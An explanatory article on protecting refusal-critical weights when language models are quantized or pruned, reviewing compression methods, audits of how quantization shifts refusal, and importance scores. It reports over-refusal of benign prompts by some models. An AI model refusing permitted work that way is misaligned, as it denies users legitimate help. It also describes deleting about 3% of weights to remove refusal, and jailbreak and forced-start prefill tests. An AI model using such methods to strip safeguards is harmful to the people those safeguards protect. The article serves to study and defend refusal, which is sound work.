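# Exempting safety-critical weights from low-bit quantization and pruning

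## What does it mean to exempt a weight from quantization or pruning?

Exempting safety-critical weights is a proposed way to compress a large language model without weakening its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Compression here means quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, or pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Both alter the model's behaviour a little, and this can affect its refusals. An engineer therefore estimates which weights matter most to refusal, leaves them unchanged, and compresses the rest. The idea comes from work in 2023 that protected a small share of weights to keep the model good at predicting ordinary text.

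### Weights, steps and rounding

A weight is a single number in one of the matrices that make up the model. Each matrix receives a list of input numbers, called activations, and computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding the results. Large models hold billions of weights, and developers usually release them in a 16-bit format (FP16 or BF16), which takes two bytes per weight. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights fill 350 GB in that format, while a B200, a large Nvidia data-centre chip, has 192 GB of memory. Size also limits speed, because when a model writes text for one user, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 could therefore, in theory, make generation up to four times as fast.

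Quantization after training works on groups of weights, often 128 at a time. For each group the software chooses a step size, divides every weight by the step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that whole number. Four bits can hold sixteen different values, for instance the integers from −8 to 7. The step itself (the "scale") goes into memory once for the whole group, in higher precision, and the chip multiplies by it to get an approximate weight back. In symbols, with Δ for the step:

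Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ)

The grid has to reach the largest weight in the group, so that weight sets the step for all the others. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.03, −0.11, 0.42 and 1.40. Dividing the largest by 7, the highest positive integer available, gives a step of 0.2. (Lin and colleagues' formula divides by 8, which would give 0.175.) With a step of 0.2, the four weights become 0, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.4. The largest is unchanged because it was already on the grid, but −0.11 has nearly doubled in size.

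Now suppose one of the four stays in 16-bit. The result depends on which one:

| Original weight | All four in 4-bit (step 0.2) | 1.40 exempt (step 0.06) | −0.11 exempt (step 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.11 | −0.2 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| 1.40 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Exempting −0.11 removes that weight's own error but doesn't change its neighbours' errors. The weight 1.40 had no error to remove, but exempting it helps its neighbours. The largest remaining weight in the group is then 0.42, so the step shrinks to 0.06 and the neighbours round to values closer to their true ones. (0.03 is exactly halfway between 0 and 0.06, so its error is 0.03 whichever way it rounds.) The neighbours benefit only if the software recomputes the step without the exempt weight.

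The next layer receives the weighted sum, so an error in a weight matters in proportion to the input that multiplies it. If the input to −0.11 is 10 and the other three inputs are 1, the correct output is 0.75. Rounding all four weights changes the output to −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Keeping −0.11 in 16-bit brings it back to 0.70, keeping 1.40 instead gives 0.62, and keeping 0.03 gives −0.17, which barely helps. The value of an exemption therefore depends on the inputs, which depend on the text the model is processing. This is why every method for choosing weights to protect starts from a sample of text. The safety proposal differs from earlier methods in its choice of sample.

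### Pruning and the mask

Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero. The pruning mask, a matrix of the same shape as the weights, has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry gives the pruned model. Exempting a weight from pruning means fixing its mask entry at 1 before the software fills in the others.

Wanda, a widely used method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the inputs it usually receives. For each output, it deletes the weights with the lowest products, with no retraining. For the four example weights and inputs above, the products are 0.03, 1.1, 0.42 and 1.40. To remove half the weights, Wanda deletes the two with products 0.03 and 0.42, which lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.30. Deleting the two smallest weights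 without regard to the inputs would remove the weights 0.03 and −0.11 and raise the output to 1.82.

Keeping an extra weight at 16 bits during quantization uses more memory but doesn't degrade the other weights. In pruning, the engineer normally fixes the share of weights to delete in advance, so protecting one weight means deleting another. If 0.42 must stay in the example and half the weights must still go, −0.11 is deleted instead, which gives the bad output, 1.82.

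The kind of pruning also affects how freely an engineer can protect individual weights. Unstructured pruning can remove any weight, which preserves accuracy best, but the scattered zeros make memory access inefficient on ordinary hardware. *ProxSparse* (2025) defines structured pruning as removing whole units, such as neurons or attention heads. This runs fast without special support but loses more accuracy. Protecting one weight then means keeping its whole unit, which is an entire layer in depth pruning, the version that *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) examines in small language models. Semi-structured pruning is a compromise between unstructured and structured pruning. It most often uses the 2:4 pattern, where every block of four consecutive weights must contain exactly two zeros, so an engineer can protect any two weights in a block but not a third, even if it is important. *SpenseGPT*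 (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Meta chips that support this pattern.

### Where the idea of exemption came from

Lin and colleagues wanted to quantize models to 3 or 4 bits without retraining. They noticed that rounding a small fraction of the weights, between 0.1% and 1%, caused most of the loss in model quality, and they called these weights salient. To test this, they quantized OPT models to 3 bits, kept some of the weight channels in FP16, and measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia. A channel here is the set of weights that all multiply the same input. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens.

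| Model | All 16-bit | All 3-bit | 1% kept, chosen by activation size | 1% kept, chosen by weight size | 1% kept at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

On OPT-6.7B, keeping 1% of channels at 16 bits lowered the perplexity from 23.54 to 11.39, against 10.86 for the uncompressed model. (An overview diagram in the same paper gives 43.2 and 13.0 for what its caption describes as the same model and setting, but the tables agree with each other on 23.54.) Keeping only 0.1% lowered it to 11.58. How the channels were chosen mattered more than how many were kept. Choosing the channels with the largest inputs worked, for the reason the −0.11 example illustrates. Choosing those with large weights was barely better than choosing at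 random, and on OPT-13B it was worse. The results for random channels also show that the gain came from picking the right channels, not merely from keeping some weights at 16 bits.

The same researchers then dropped the 16-bit channels from their method. The extra memory was negligible at 0.1%, but a matrix that mixes two number formats is awkward to store and slow to multiply on a GPU. They replaced exemption with scaling, which multiplies the weights in a salient channel by a factor s greater than 1 before rounding and divides the corresponding input by s when the model runs. The two operations would cancel if there were no rounding. Rounding still changes each weight by about as much as before, a quarter of a step on average, but dividing the input by s reduces that error's effect on the output by a factor of s.

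In the running example, doubling −0.11 gives −0.22, which rounds to −0.2, and halving again gives −0.1. The error falls from 0.09 to 0.01, and every stored number is still a 4-bit integer. But if s is too large, the scaled weight becomes the largest in its group and widens the rounding step for the other weights. On OPT-6.7B, Lin and colleagues found that scaling the salient channels by 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92, while scaling them by 4 gave 12.36. Their final method searches for a suitable factor for each channel. It matched the 1% exemption on that model (11.39), did slightly better on three other sizes and slightly worse on one.

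This final method is what people mean by AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization. A model quantized with AWQ therefore contains no exempt weights, even though the AWQ paper is the usual reference for exempting 1% of them. AWQ is still in use, and *Towards Green AI* (2026) covers it in a study of the energy that quantized models consume. The large improvements described above were at 3 bits on older models. At 4 bits, there is little loss on ordinary text to recover. Plain rounding raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.73, and AWQ brought it down to 5.60.

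*SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) kept the exemptions but applied them to individual weights instead of whole channels. The method estimates how much a layer's output would change if it rounded a given weight and then adjusted the other weights to compensate as well as possible. Weights whose rounding would still change the output a lot count as outliers. In some matrices, 1% of the weights accounted for over 75% of the total error. SpQR stores the outliers, around 1% of the model at most, in a separate list of 16-bit values and positions, and quantizes the other weights to 3 or 4 bits. It also computes the group scales without the outliers, so it gets both benefits in the first table. A stored 16-bit value may differ from the original weight, because the algorithm may adjust it to cancel errors elsewhere in the matrix.

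On LLaMA-7B, SpQR reached a perplexity of 5.73 at an average of 4.63 bits per weight, compared with 5.68 for the 16-bit model and 6.43 for plain 4-bit rounding. Some of that gain comes from the method's very small groups of weights rather than its handling of outliers. To get a speedup, Dettmers and colleagues had to write their own routine for multiplying with the outlier list. The model ran 20–30% faster than in 16-bit with this routine, but no faster with the standard PyTorch one.

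*AlignQuant* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes a mismatch between fine-grained choices of precision and the regular blocks in which GPUs load and multiply numbers. To address it, the method gives each rectangular tile of a matrix either 4 or 8 bits and never varies the precision inside a tile. This is much coarser than protecting single weights wherever they lie in the matrix.

### Refusal and how researchers measure it

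A language model learns most of its abilities in pretraining, from very large amounts of text. Whether it refuses a harmful request depends mostly on post-training, when developers train it on examples of good answers, including refusals, or reward it for answers that people prefer. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) points out that refusal is therefore a learned behaviour that later changes to the model can weaken.

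The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, so a lower rate is safer. The name is a little misleading, since the "attack" is often just a plainly worded request. Studies judge the responses in different ways. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave the model 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Other studies use a second language model trained to recognise harmful answers.

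The two approaches often agree, but compressed models pose a special difficulty because a badly damaged model may neither refuse nor help. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports an extreme case. One 8-bit method damaged Gemma-7B-Instruct so badly that it produced only invalid or irrelevant text. The recorded ASR was 100%, even though nobody could have learned anything dangerous from the output. The paper rightly leaves that combination out of its later analysis, but milder cases are harder to spot.

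ASR also doesn't measure over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero but be useless. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of benign ones. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of benign ones. Either rate alone would be misleading, so both are needed to support a claim that a method "preserves refusal".

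### The proposal

AWQ and SpQR, both from 2023, identify the weights whose quantization does the most damage on ordinary text. The safety version of exemption applies the same methods to refusal data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. This plausibly identifies different weights. Harmful requests make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a weight that matters only when the model refuses one would have little measurable effect on results from a sample of web pages, and a quantizer tuned on that sample would have no basis for protecting it.

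To exempt weights, an engineer first runs refusal data through the original 16-bit model and gives every weight an importance score, which estimates how much the refusals depend on it. The engineer then ranks the weights by score and selects the top fraction, k. The selected weights stay in 16-bit while the rest go to 4-bit, or are kept when other weights are pruned. Al Hakim and colleagues follow this scheme but add a second score for fairness and rank the weights by the sum. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests exemption as one variant of a broader method. Its main method retrains selected weights after quantization, so the results of that main method shouldn't count as evidence about exemption.

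Most versions also try to separate refusal from general ability. Wei and colleagues explain the difficulty with a request for five steps to commit a fraud. Refusing it properly requires identifying the request for a list of steps, recognising that fraud is illegal and harmful, and writing a polite refusal. Much of that is ordinary language skill, so many weights that score high on refusal data also score high on other data. The common remedy is to compute a second set of scores on general data (harmless text or instructions) and discount weights that rank high there too.

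SpQR's score includes the rounding error, so a weight already on the quantization grid scores zero. The scores used for refusal mostly come from pruning research or from gradients, and they estimate how sensitive the model is to a weight, but not how far rounding would move it. In the example group, such a score might well rank 1.40 first, even though rounding doesn't change it. Some weights may therefore be protected unnecessarily.

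Exempting safety-critical weights assumes that refusal depends heavily on a small set of weights, and that scores on refusal data can find it. The best-known support comes from Wei and colleagues, who isolated and deleted about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models. The attack success rate rose from 0 to over 90%, while scores on general tasks mostly held up. Zong and colleagues found a related concentration at a coarser scale. When they copied parts of safety-trained models into matching models without the safety training, the feed-forward (MLP) weights carried over at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights.

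Other results fit the assumption less well. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the search with ten different sets of harmful prompts and found only low to moderate overlap between the weights identified. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing 30 supposedly safety-critical components left the rate of genuine refusals at 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after removing random ones. Those were larger components in an already heavily pruned model, so the result is only loosely comparable to removing single weights. Zong and colleagues also found that adding further safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. This suggests that the contributions don't simply add up, which is a difficulty for any method that scores weights one at a time and selects the highest-scoring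 ones.

Exempting the safety-critical weights works only if refusal survives when nearly all the other weights are disturbed. The 3% result does not establish this, even if it is entirely right, because Wei and colleagues deleted the chosen weights and left the others intact. That shows that refusal fails without the chosen weights, but not that preserving them is enough. The same paper's closest test of exemption froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the others, and freezing protected refusal only against small changes. Quantization may well be a gentler test, because rounding does not push a model towards new behaviour as fine-tuning does.

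## Does ordinary 4-bit quantization weaken refusal, and is the damage in particular weights?

Ordinary 4-bit quantization weakens refusal in some models, has little effect in others, and sometimes makes a model refuse more. Exempting safety-critical weights makes sense only where quantization weakens refusal and a small set of weights is responsible. There is almost no evidence that the damage is concentrated in this way.

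### What the audits found

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, put 1,067 provocative questions to several quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe, and it agreed with human raters 92% of the time. The share of safe answers was as follows:

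| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 16-bit | 93.06% | 84.82% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.03% | 77.88% |

The ranking of the 4-bit methods depends on the model. QUIK was the safest on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. This matters for exemption because QUIK leaves some salient weights unquantized, though it doesn't select them for their role in refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest this may be why Llama stayed safe, but the same feature did not keep Mistral safe. The number of bits doesn't reliably predict safety either, since Llama gave more safe answers at 2 bits under AQLM than at 4 bits under QuIP#. Kharinaev and colleagues have since extended the audit to 66 quantized variants and still find no method consistently the safest.

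*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger effects in an audit of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. It covers AWQ, GPTQ (another common 4-bit method) and a range of builds for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The largest change in refusal rate, as measured by a judge model, was 57 percentage points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Among the llama.cpp builds, the largest change was 16 points at 2 bits and 8 points at 3 bits. With Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit llama.cpp format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points.

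Measured by counting refusal phrases instead of asking a judge, the drops are even larger. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which documents the same experiments, defines the two measures separately, which is probably why 68 exceeds the 57-point maximum above. The measures can differ widely, and on Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M their refusal rates are 65 points apart.

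Kadadekar was mainly concerned that an engineer who checked only text quality would miss these failures. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusal fell by at least 10 points while the quality score stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a second judge didn't change any of those classifications.

Rounding alone may not have caused the biggest losses. Kadadekar ran the AWQ, GPTQ and llama.cpp builds in different software, so the difference between the AWQ and Q4_K_M results could also come from how the programs format a prompt or generate text. Llama-3.2-1B's quality score also rose by 8 points after quantization. Rounding normally makes a model's text slightly worse, so a gain that large suggests something else in the set-up changed too.

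Other audits found less damage. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models and used six judge models to score the replies. Quantizing to 4 bits with AWQ lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

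Two 4-bit builds of one model can shift refusal in opposite directions. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The original model fulfilled 44 of them (14.7%), an AWQ build 33 (11.0%) and another 4-bit build 57 (19.0%). With so few prompts, either build's difference from the original could be chance, but the gap between the two builds is harder to dismiss.

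The smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed a much larger apparent loss of refusal, with fulfilment rising from 56.7% to 77.6% under the same non-AWQ method. The share of incoherent replies (over 30% of three-word sequences repeated) also rose, from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, the model kept repeating sentences about "insinuating". Some of the apparent loss of refusal is therefore probably a loss of the ability to write, as with the damaged Gemma model described earlier.

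Al Hakim and colleagues call the literature on post-training quantization inconclusive, which is fair. The audits differ in their models, prompts, judges and software. None tested a model with equally large errors from a source other than rounding, so they can't show whether the particular rounding errors changed refusal or any errors of that size would have.

### Changed answers and changed rates

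*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this question on three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance and compared each modified model with its original on the same prompts. The analysis distinguishes churn from shift. *Churn* is the share of prompts on which the verdict changes, from harmful to harmless or the reverse. *Shift* is the change in the overall rate of harmful replies. If ten verdicts change from harmless to harmful and ten others change from harmful to harmless, all twenty count towards churn, but the shift is zero.

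To find out how often the judge's verdicts change under a modification that should have no effect, Kaya tested 8-bit copies of the models. These copies predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but they worded their responses differently for most prompts. The judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B, while the overall rates shifted by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points.

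Kaya's explanation starts from the way the models generated text, which was always to pick the most likely next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different beginning. A reply that was close to the boundary between refusing and complying can end up on either side. (Rerunning the unchanged 16-bit models gave identical text every time, so the software itself added no randomness.)

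Ordinary sampling settings produce as much churn as quantization does. Most deployed chatbots choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. When Kaya sampled twice from the same 16-bit model, the verdicts differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama. Chen and colleagues show an example in which Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing when they lowered the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7. Prasad and Pal found that higher temperatures made individual decisions much less stable in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

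A list of prompts that the original refused and the 4-bit copy answered is therefore weak evidence of damage. Almost any copy would answer some prompts that the original refused and refuse some that it answered, and the list leaves out the second group. In one of Kaya's tests, Llama's 4-bit build changed the verdict on 104 of 562 prompts, 52 in each direction, so the rate of harmful replies didn't change.

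### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya's main 4-bit builds used plain rounding in groups of 64 weights, the default in Apple's MLX software. Kaya ran two tests on them. In the forced start, the model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, formatted as if the model had written them. Kaya measured whether it continued into harmful content or backed out. Refusal is weakest here, so erosion should be easiest to detect. Kaya doesn't present this as a realistic attack, since someone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. In the free start, the model received a jailbreak prompt, a harmful request written to get around refusal, and began its own reply.

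Under the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B was less safe after 4-bit quantization. The judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original model's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit build's, an increase of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The verdict changed on 101 prompts, 68 towards harm and 33 away from it, which would be very unlikely if both directions were equally probable. The other two models showed no significant shift.

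Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, across all three models, without knowing which build each reply came from. By these labels, Qwen's shift was +19.4 points, three times the judge's figure. Replies were cut off at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit. Many began with something like a refusal, then started to comply just before the cutoff. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it already contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it.

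The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. The interval around the human-labelled figure is wide, from +6.0 to +33.4, because Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found both replies harmless, so each labelled pair represents about sixteen prompts. Kaya was also the only annotator. But among the pairs where the judge's verdicts on the two replies differed, Kaya, labelling blind, found harm only in the 4-bit model's reply in 34 and only in the original model's reply in 9. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, also gave a positive shift, of +11.0.

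Llama-3.2-3B instead complied less often after quantization, but only in the free start. On 400 held-out jailbreak prompts, the original complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (interval −14.0 to −6.2). Kaya had first found a drop of 14.5 points on a separate set of 200 prompts. Retesting on fresh prompts was sensible because Qwen3-4B's rise of 10.0 points on the first set shrank to 3.8 on the second and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

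Jailbreaks succeeded less often against the 4-bit Llama, seemingly because it became more likely to refuse requests written in the style of a jailbreak, not because it got better at recognising harm. Its refusals of harmless requests in that style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests didn't change. The comparison is exploratory and rests on only 22 changed verdicts out of 210 prompts.

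The shifts also don't follow the general quality of the builds. Of the three models, Llama lost the least ability to predict ordinary text but had the largest shift on jailbreaks. MXFP4, a format that stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, damaged text prediction the most in every model but left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour under the forced start unchanged (−0.7 points).

### Comparing rounding with other errors of the same size

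These shifts could come from the size of the rounding errors or from their particular pattern. If size is the cause, any disturbance that large should make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama more cautious. To test this, Kaya built models with errors as large as those of 4-bit rounding but arranged differently.

The rounding error E is the quantized weight minus the original weight. The *mirror* subtracts E from the original weight instead of adding it, so every weight moves the same distance in the opposite direction. *Shuffled* versions keep the error values but assign them to different weights within each group. *Gaussian* versions replace the error values with random noise, scaled to have the same total size in each row of the matrix. Kaya also made versions with half the error and twice the error.

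The four example weights from earlier (0.03, −0.11, 0.42 and 1.40) show what to expect in a single layer. Rounding them to 0, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 introduces errors of −0.03, −0.09, −0.02 and 0. With the same inputs as before (1, 10, 1 and 1), the correct output is 0.75.

| Version | Weights | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounded | 0, −0.2, 0.4, 1.4 | −0.20 | −0.95 |
| Mirror | 0.06, −0.02, 0.44, 1.40 | 1.70 | +0.95 |
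| Half the error | 0.015, −0.155, 0.41, 1.40 | 0.275 | −0.475 |
| Shuffled (one of many) | −0.06, −0.11, 0.39, 1.38 | 0.61 | −0.14 |

Mirroring the error exactly reverses the change in the output, and halving the error halves the change, because the output is a weighted sum. Shuffling the errors has little effect in this case because the largest error no longer falls on the weight with the largest input. A language model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and refusal is a yes-or-no outcome of the whole computation, so the refusal rate may not behave like the output of one layer.

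To a fair approximation, it did. The table gives the shift in percentage points for each model in the setting where the 4-bit build had moved it:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six shuffled or Gaussian errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or Gaussian errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
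| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random errors produced an average shift close to zero, and the real builds differed from that average by more than chance would explain. The shift also grew almost linearly as Kaya scaled the real error from −1 (the mirror) to 2. So the direction of the shift comes from the specific rounding error, rather than from a tendency of either model to shift one way whenever it is disturbed.

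The evidence for Llama is less clear than for Qwen. Neither mirror result is significant on its own, although each differs clearly from its real build. Llama's three shuffled versions all reduced compliance, by 7.3, 1.0 and 6.0 points, while its three Gaussian versions all raised it. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift may not reverse when the error's sign is flipped. Six random draws per model are also a small sample for describing the effects of random errors.

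If the exact error matters, other ways of rounding the same model should give different results, and they did. An AWQ build reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly (−1.2 for Qwen and +2.5 for Llama), even though it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the verdicts. Kadadekar also found small changes with Q4_K_M, but Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B lost 23 points of refusal on plain harmful requests, while Kaya's showed no shift on jailbreaks. The prompts, the software and the way of counting refusals all differed, so the results don't strictly conflict, but we clearly can't predict much about how a particular build will behave from the name of its method.

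### What this means for exempting weights

Some 4-bit builds, including Kaya's Q4_K_M builds, show no loss of refusal for exemption to repair, at least in the settings tested. Llama's default 4-bit quantization lowered its compliance with jailbreaks from 45.0% to 34.8% and made it refuse more harmless requests. An exemption that worked perfectly would undo both changes. An engineer would therefore have to measure refusal in the unprotected build before knowing whether protection was worthwhile, or even whether it would raise or lower refusal. An ordinary quality check could miss the change. With half the rounding error, Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, but its ability to predict text had changed too little for such a check to detect.

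The near-straight line also suggests how individual weights might contribute. Let eᵢ be the rounding error of weight i, and gᵢ the change in the rate of harmful replies per unit of error in that weight. If small errors simply add up, then

shift ≈ Σ gᵢ · eᵢ

and exempting a weight removes its term from the sum. The terms can have either sign. Some rounding errors push the model towards compliance and others towards refusal, and the build's shift is what remains after most of them cancel. A score that measures only how sensitive refusal is to a weight gives the size of gᵢ but not the sign of the product. It could rank a weight highly whose rounding error happens to make the model safer, and exempting that weight would do harm. This goes a step beyond Kaya's data, which show that behaviour is nearly linear along one line through the space of possible weights and not that every weight adds its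 own separate share.

Exemption could still work if a few terms dominate the sum. Restoring a thousandth of the weights to 16-bit would take little extra memory, and it would remove most of Qwen's shift if those weights carried most of it. It would remove almost none if the shift came from small changes to hundreds of millions of weights. We can't tell from Kaya's experiment which is the case, because every version disturbed all the quantized matrices at once. A direct test would add the real error only to the top-scoring weights, and then only to all the others.

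One build in the study used MLX's mixed recipe, which stores some matrices in 6 bits and the rest in 4. The 6-bit matrices are the value projections (part of the attention mechanism) and the down projections (part of the feed-forward blocks), in the first and last eighth of the layers and in every third layer between. This raises the average from 4.50 to 4.77 bits per weight. Qwen's shift was +8.0 points under this recipe, compared with +6.2 under plain 4-bit rounding, so the extra bits didn't remove the problem. But the recipe covers whole matrices, chosen without regard to refusal, and still rounds them, so this result is weak evidence about exempting weights that score high on refusal data.

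Kadadekar looked more directly at where the rounding error falls. In each layer examined, safety-associated neurons were defined as the 5% whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Across the AWQ and GPTQ builds, these neurons took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This seems to favour exempting them, but the extra error can't by itself explain why some builds lost their refusals without losing quality, because the ratio was about the same in the other builds. Kadadekar also didn't restore the neurons to 16-bit and measure refusal again, which a test of exemption would require.

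Exempting weights changes the rounding error, including the errors of neighbouring weights if the software recomputes the group's step size. In Kaya's experiment on Llama, random errors of equal size changed compliance by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points. If a protected build refuses 5 points more often than an unprotected one, the gain may therefore be due to chance, unless the protected build also refuses more often than several builds that exempt the same number of randomly chosen weights.

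## How is a weight scored for its importance to refusal?

Most methods for scoring a weight's importance to refusal start from a gradient, because one forward and backward pass through the model gives a gradient for every weight. Measuring importance directly would require altering each weight in turn and rerunning the refusal data, which is impractical for billions of weights. The methods differ in the change they assume, such as deleting a weight or rounding it, and these assumptions can produce very different rankings.

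### Deleting a weight and rounding a weight

The calculation starts from a loss, a number that measures how unlikely the model finds a given reply. For a harmful request paired with a refusal, the loss is

L = −log p(refusal | request)

where p is the probability that the model writes exactly that refusal. A higher loss means a less likely refusal. The gradient g = ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as one weight w changes. (In the previous section, g was the slope of the rate of harmful replies. That rate is a count of yes-or-no outcomes, so no backward pass can compute its slope, and the loss stands in for it.) If the weight changes by a small amount d, a Taylor expansion gives

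L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½·h·d²

where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. The simplest scores keep only the term g·d and drop its sign.

Deleting a weight sets it to zero, so the change d is −w and the score is |w·g|, where g is the gradient. This is the SNIP score, named after a 2019 pruning method. Wei and colleagues used it to find safety-critical weights, computing it separately for each refusal and then averaging. Rounding a weight changes it to Q(w), so d is the rounding error and the score is |g|·|Q(w) − w|. The rounding error is normally at most half a quantization step, whereas SNIP multiplies the gradient by the full size of the weight.

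Suppose the four example weights have refusal gradients of 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and 4-bit rounding with a step of 0.2 produces the same errors as before:

| Weight | Gradient | Size of rounding error | SNIP score | Rounding score | Total rounding score left if this weight is exempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| −0.11 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
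| 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 1.40 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.16 |

With no exemptions, the rounding scores add up to 0.25. SNIP ranks the 0.42 weight first because deleting it would be a large change. But rounding only moves it to 0.4, so exempting it lowers the total only to 0.24. The rounding score ranks the 0.03 weight first, and exempting that weight lowers the total to 0.10. For an engineer who can keep only one weight at 16 bits, SNIP's choice is the worst of the four, though it would be the right one for pruning. The two scores are equal for the 0.03 weight because 4-bit rounding turns it into 0, which is the same as deleting it.

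The rounding score can also underrate a weight. It is zero for 1.40, which has no rounding error, yet exempting 1.40 shrinks the step for its neighbours and helps as much as exempting −0.11. Any score that treats each weight separately leaves out this effect.

### Task-Circuit Quantization

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, built a compression method on the rounding score. They first quantize every weight and record how far each one moves. They multiply each weight's distance by its gradient, keep the top-scoring weights (about 0.35% of the total) in 16-bit, and quantize the rest again from the original values.

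The recorded distance is only an estimate of the final rounding error. The method uses GPTQ, which rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the columns still to come so that they cancel some of the error. Exempting weights changes those adjustments. A weight that landed almost exactly on the grid in the trial run scores nearly zero, however large its gradient, and may then land somewhere else in the real run. As a safeguard, Xiao and colleagues also multiply by the size of the weight:

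score = |w| · |g| · |Q(w) − w|

In the example this gives 0.0045, 0.0099, 0.0042 and 0, so −0.11 comes first.

They compared this score with simpler ones on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing only the rule for choosing the exempt weights. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing gives 25%. The uncompressed model scored 66.5%. When quantized with GPTQ and no exemptions, it scored 56.3% at 3 bits and 26.8% at 2 bits.

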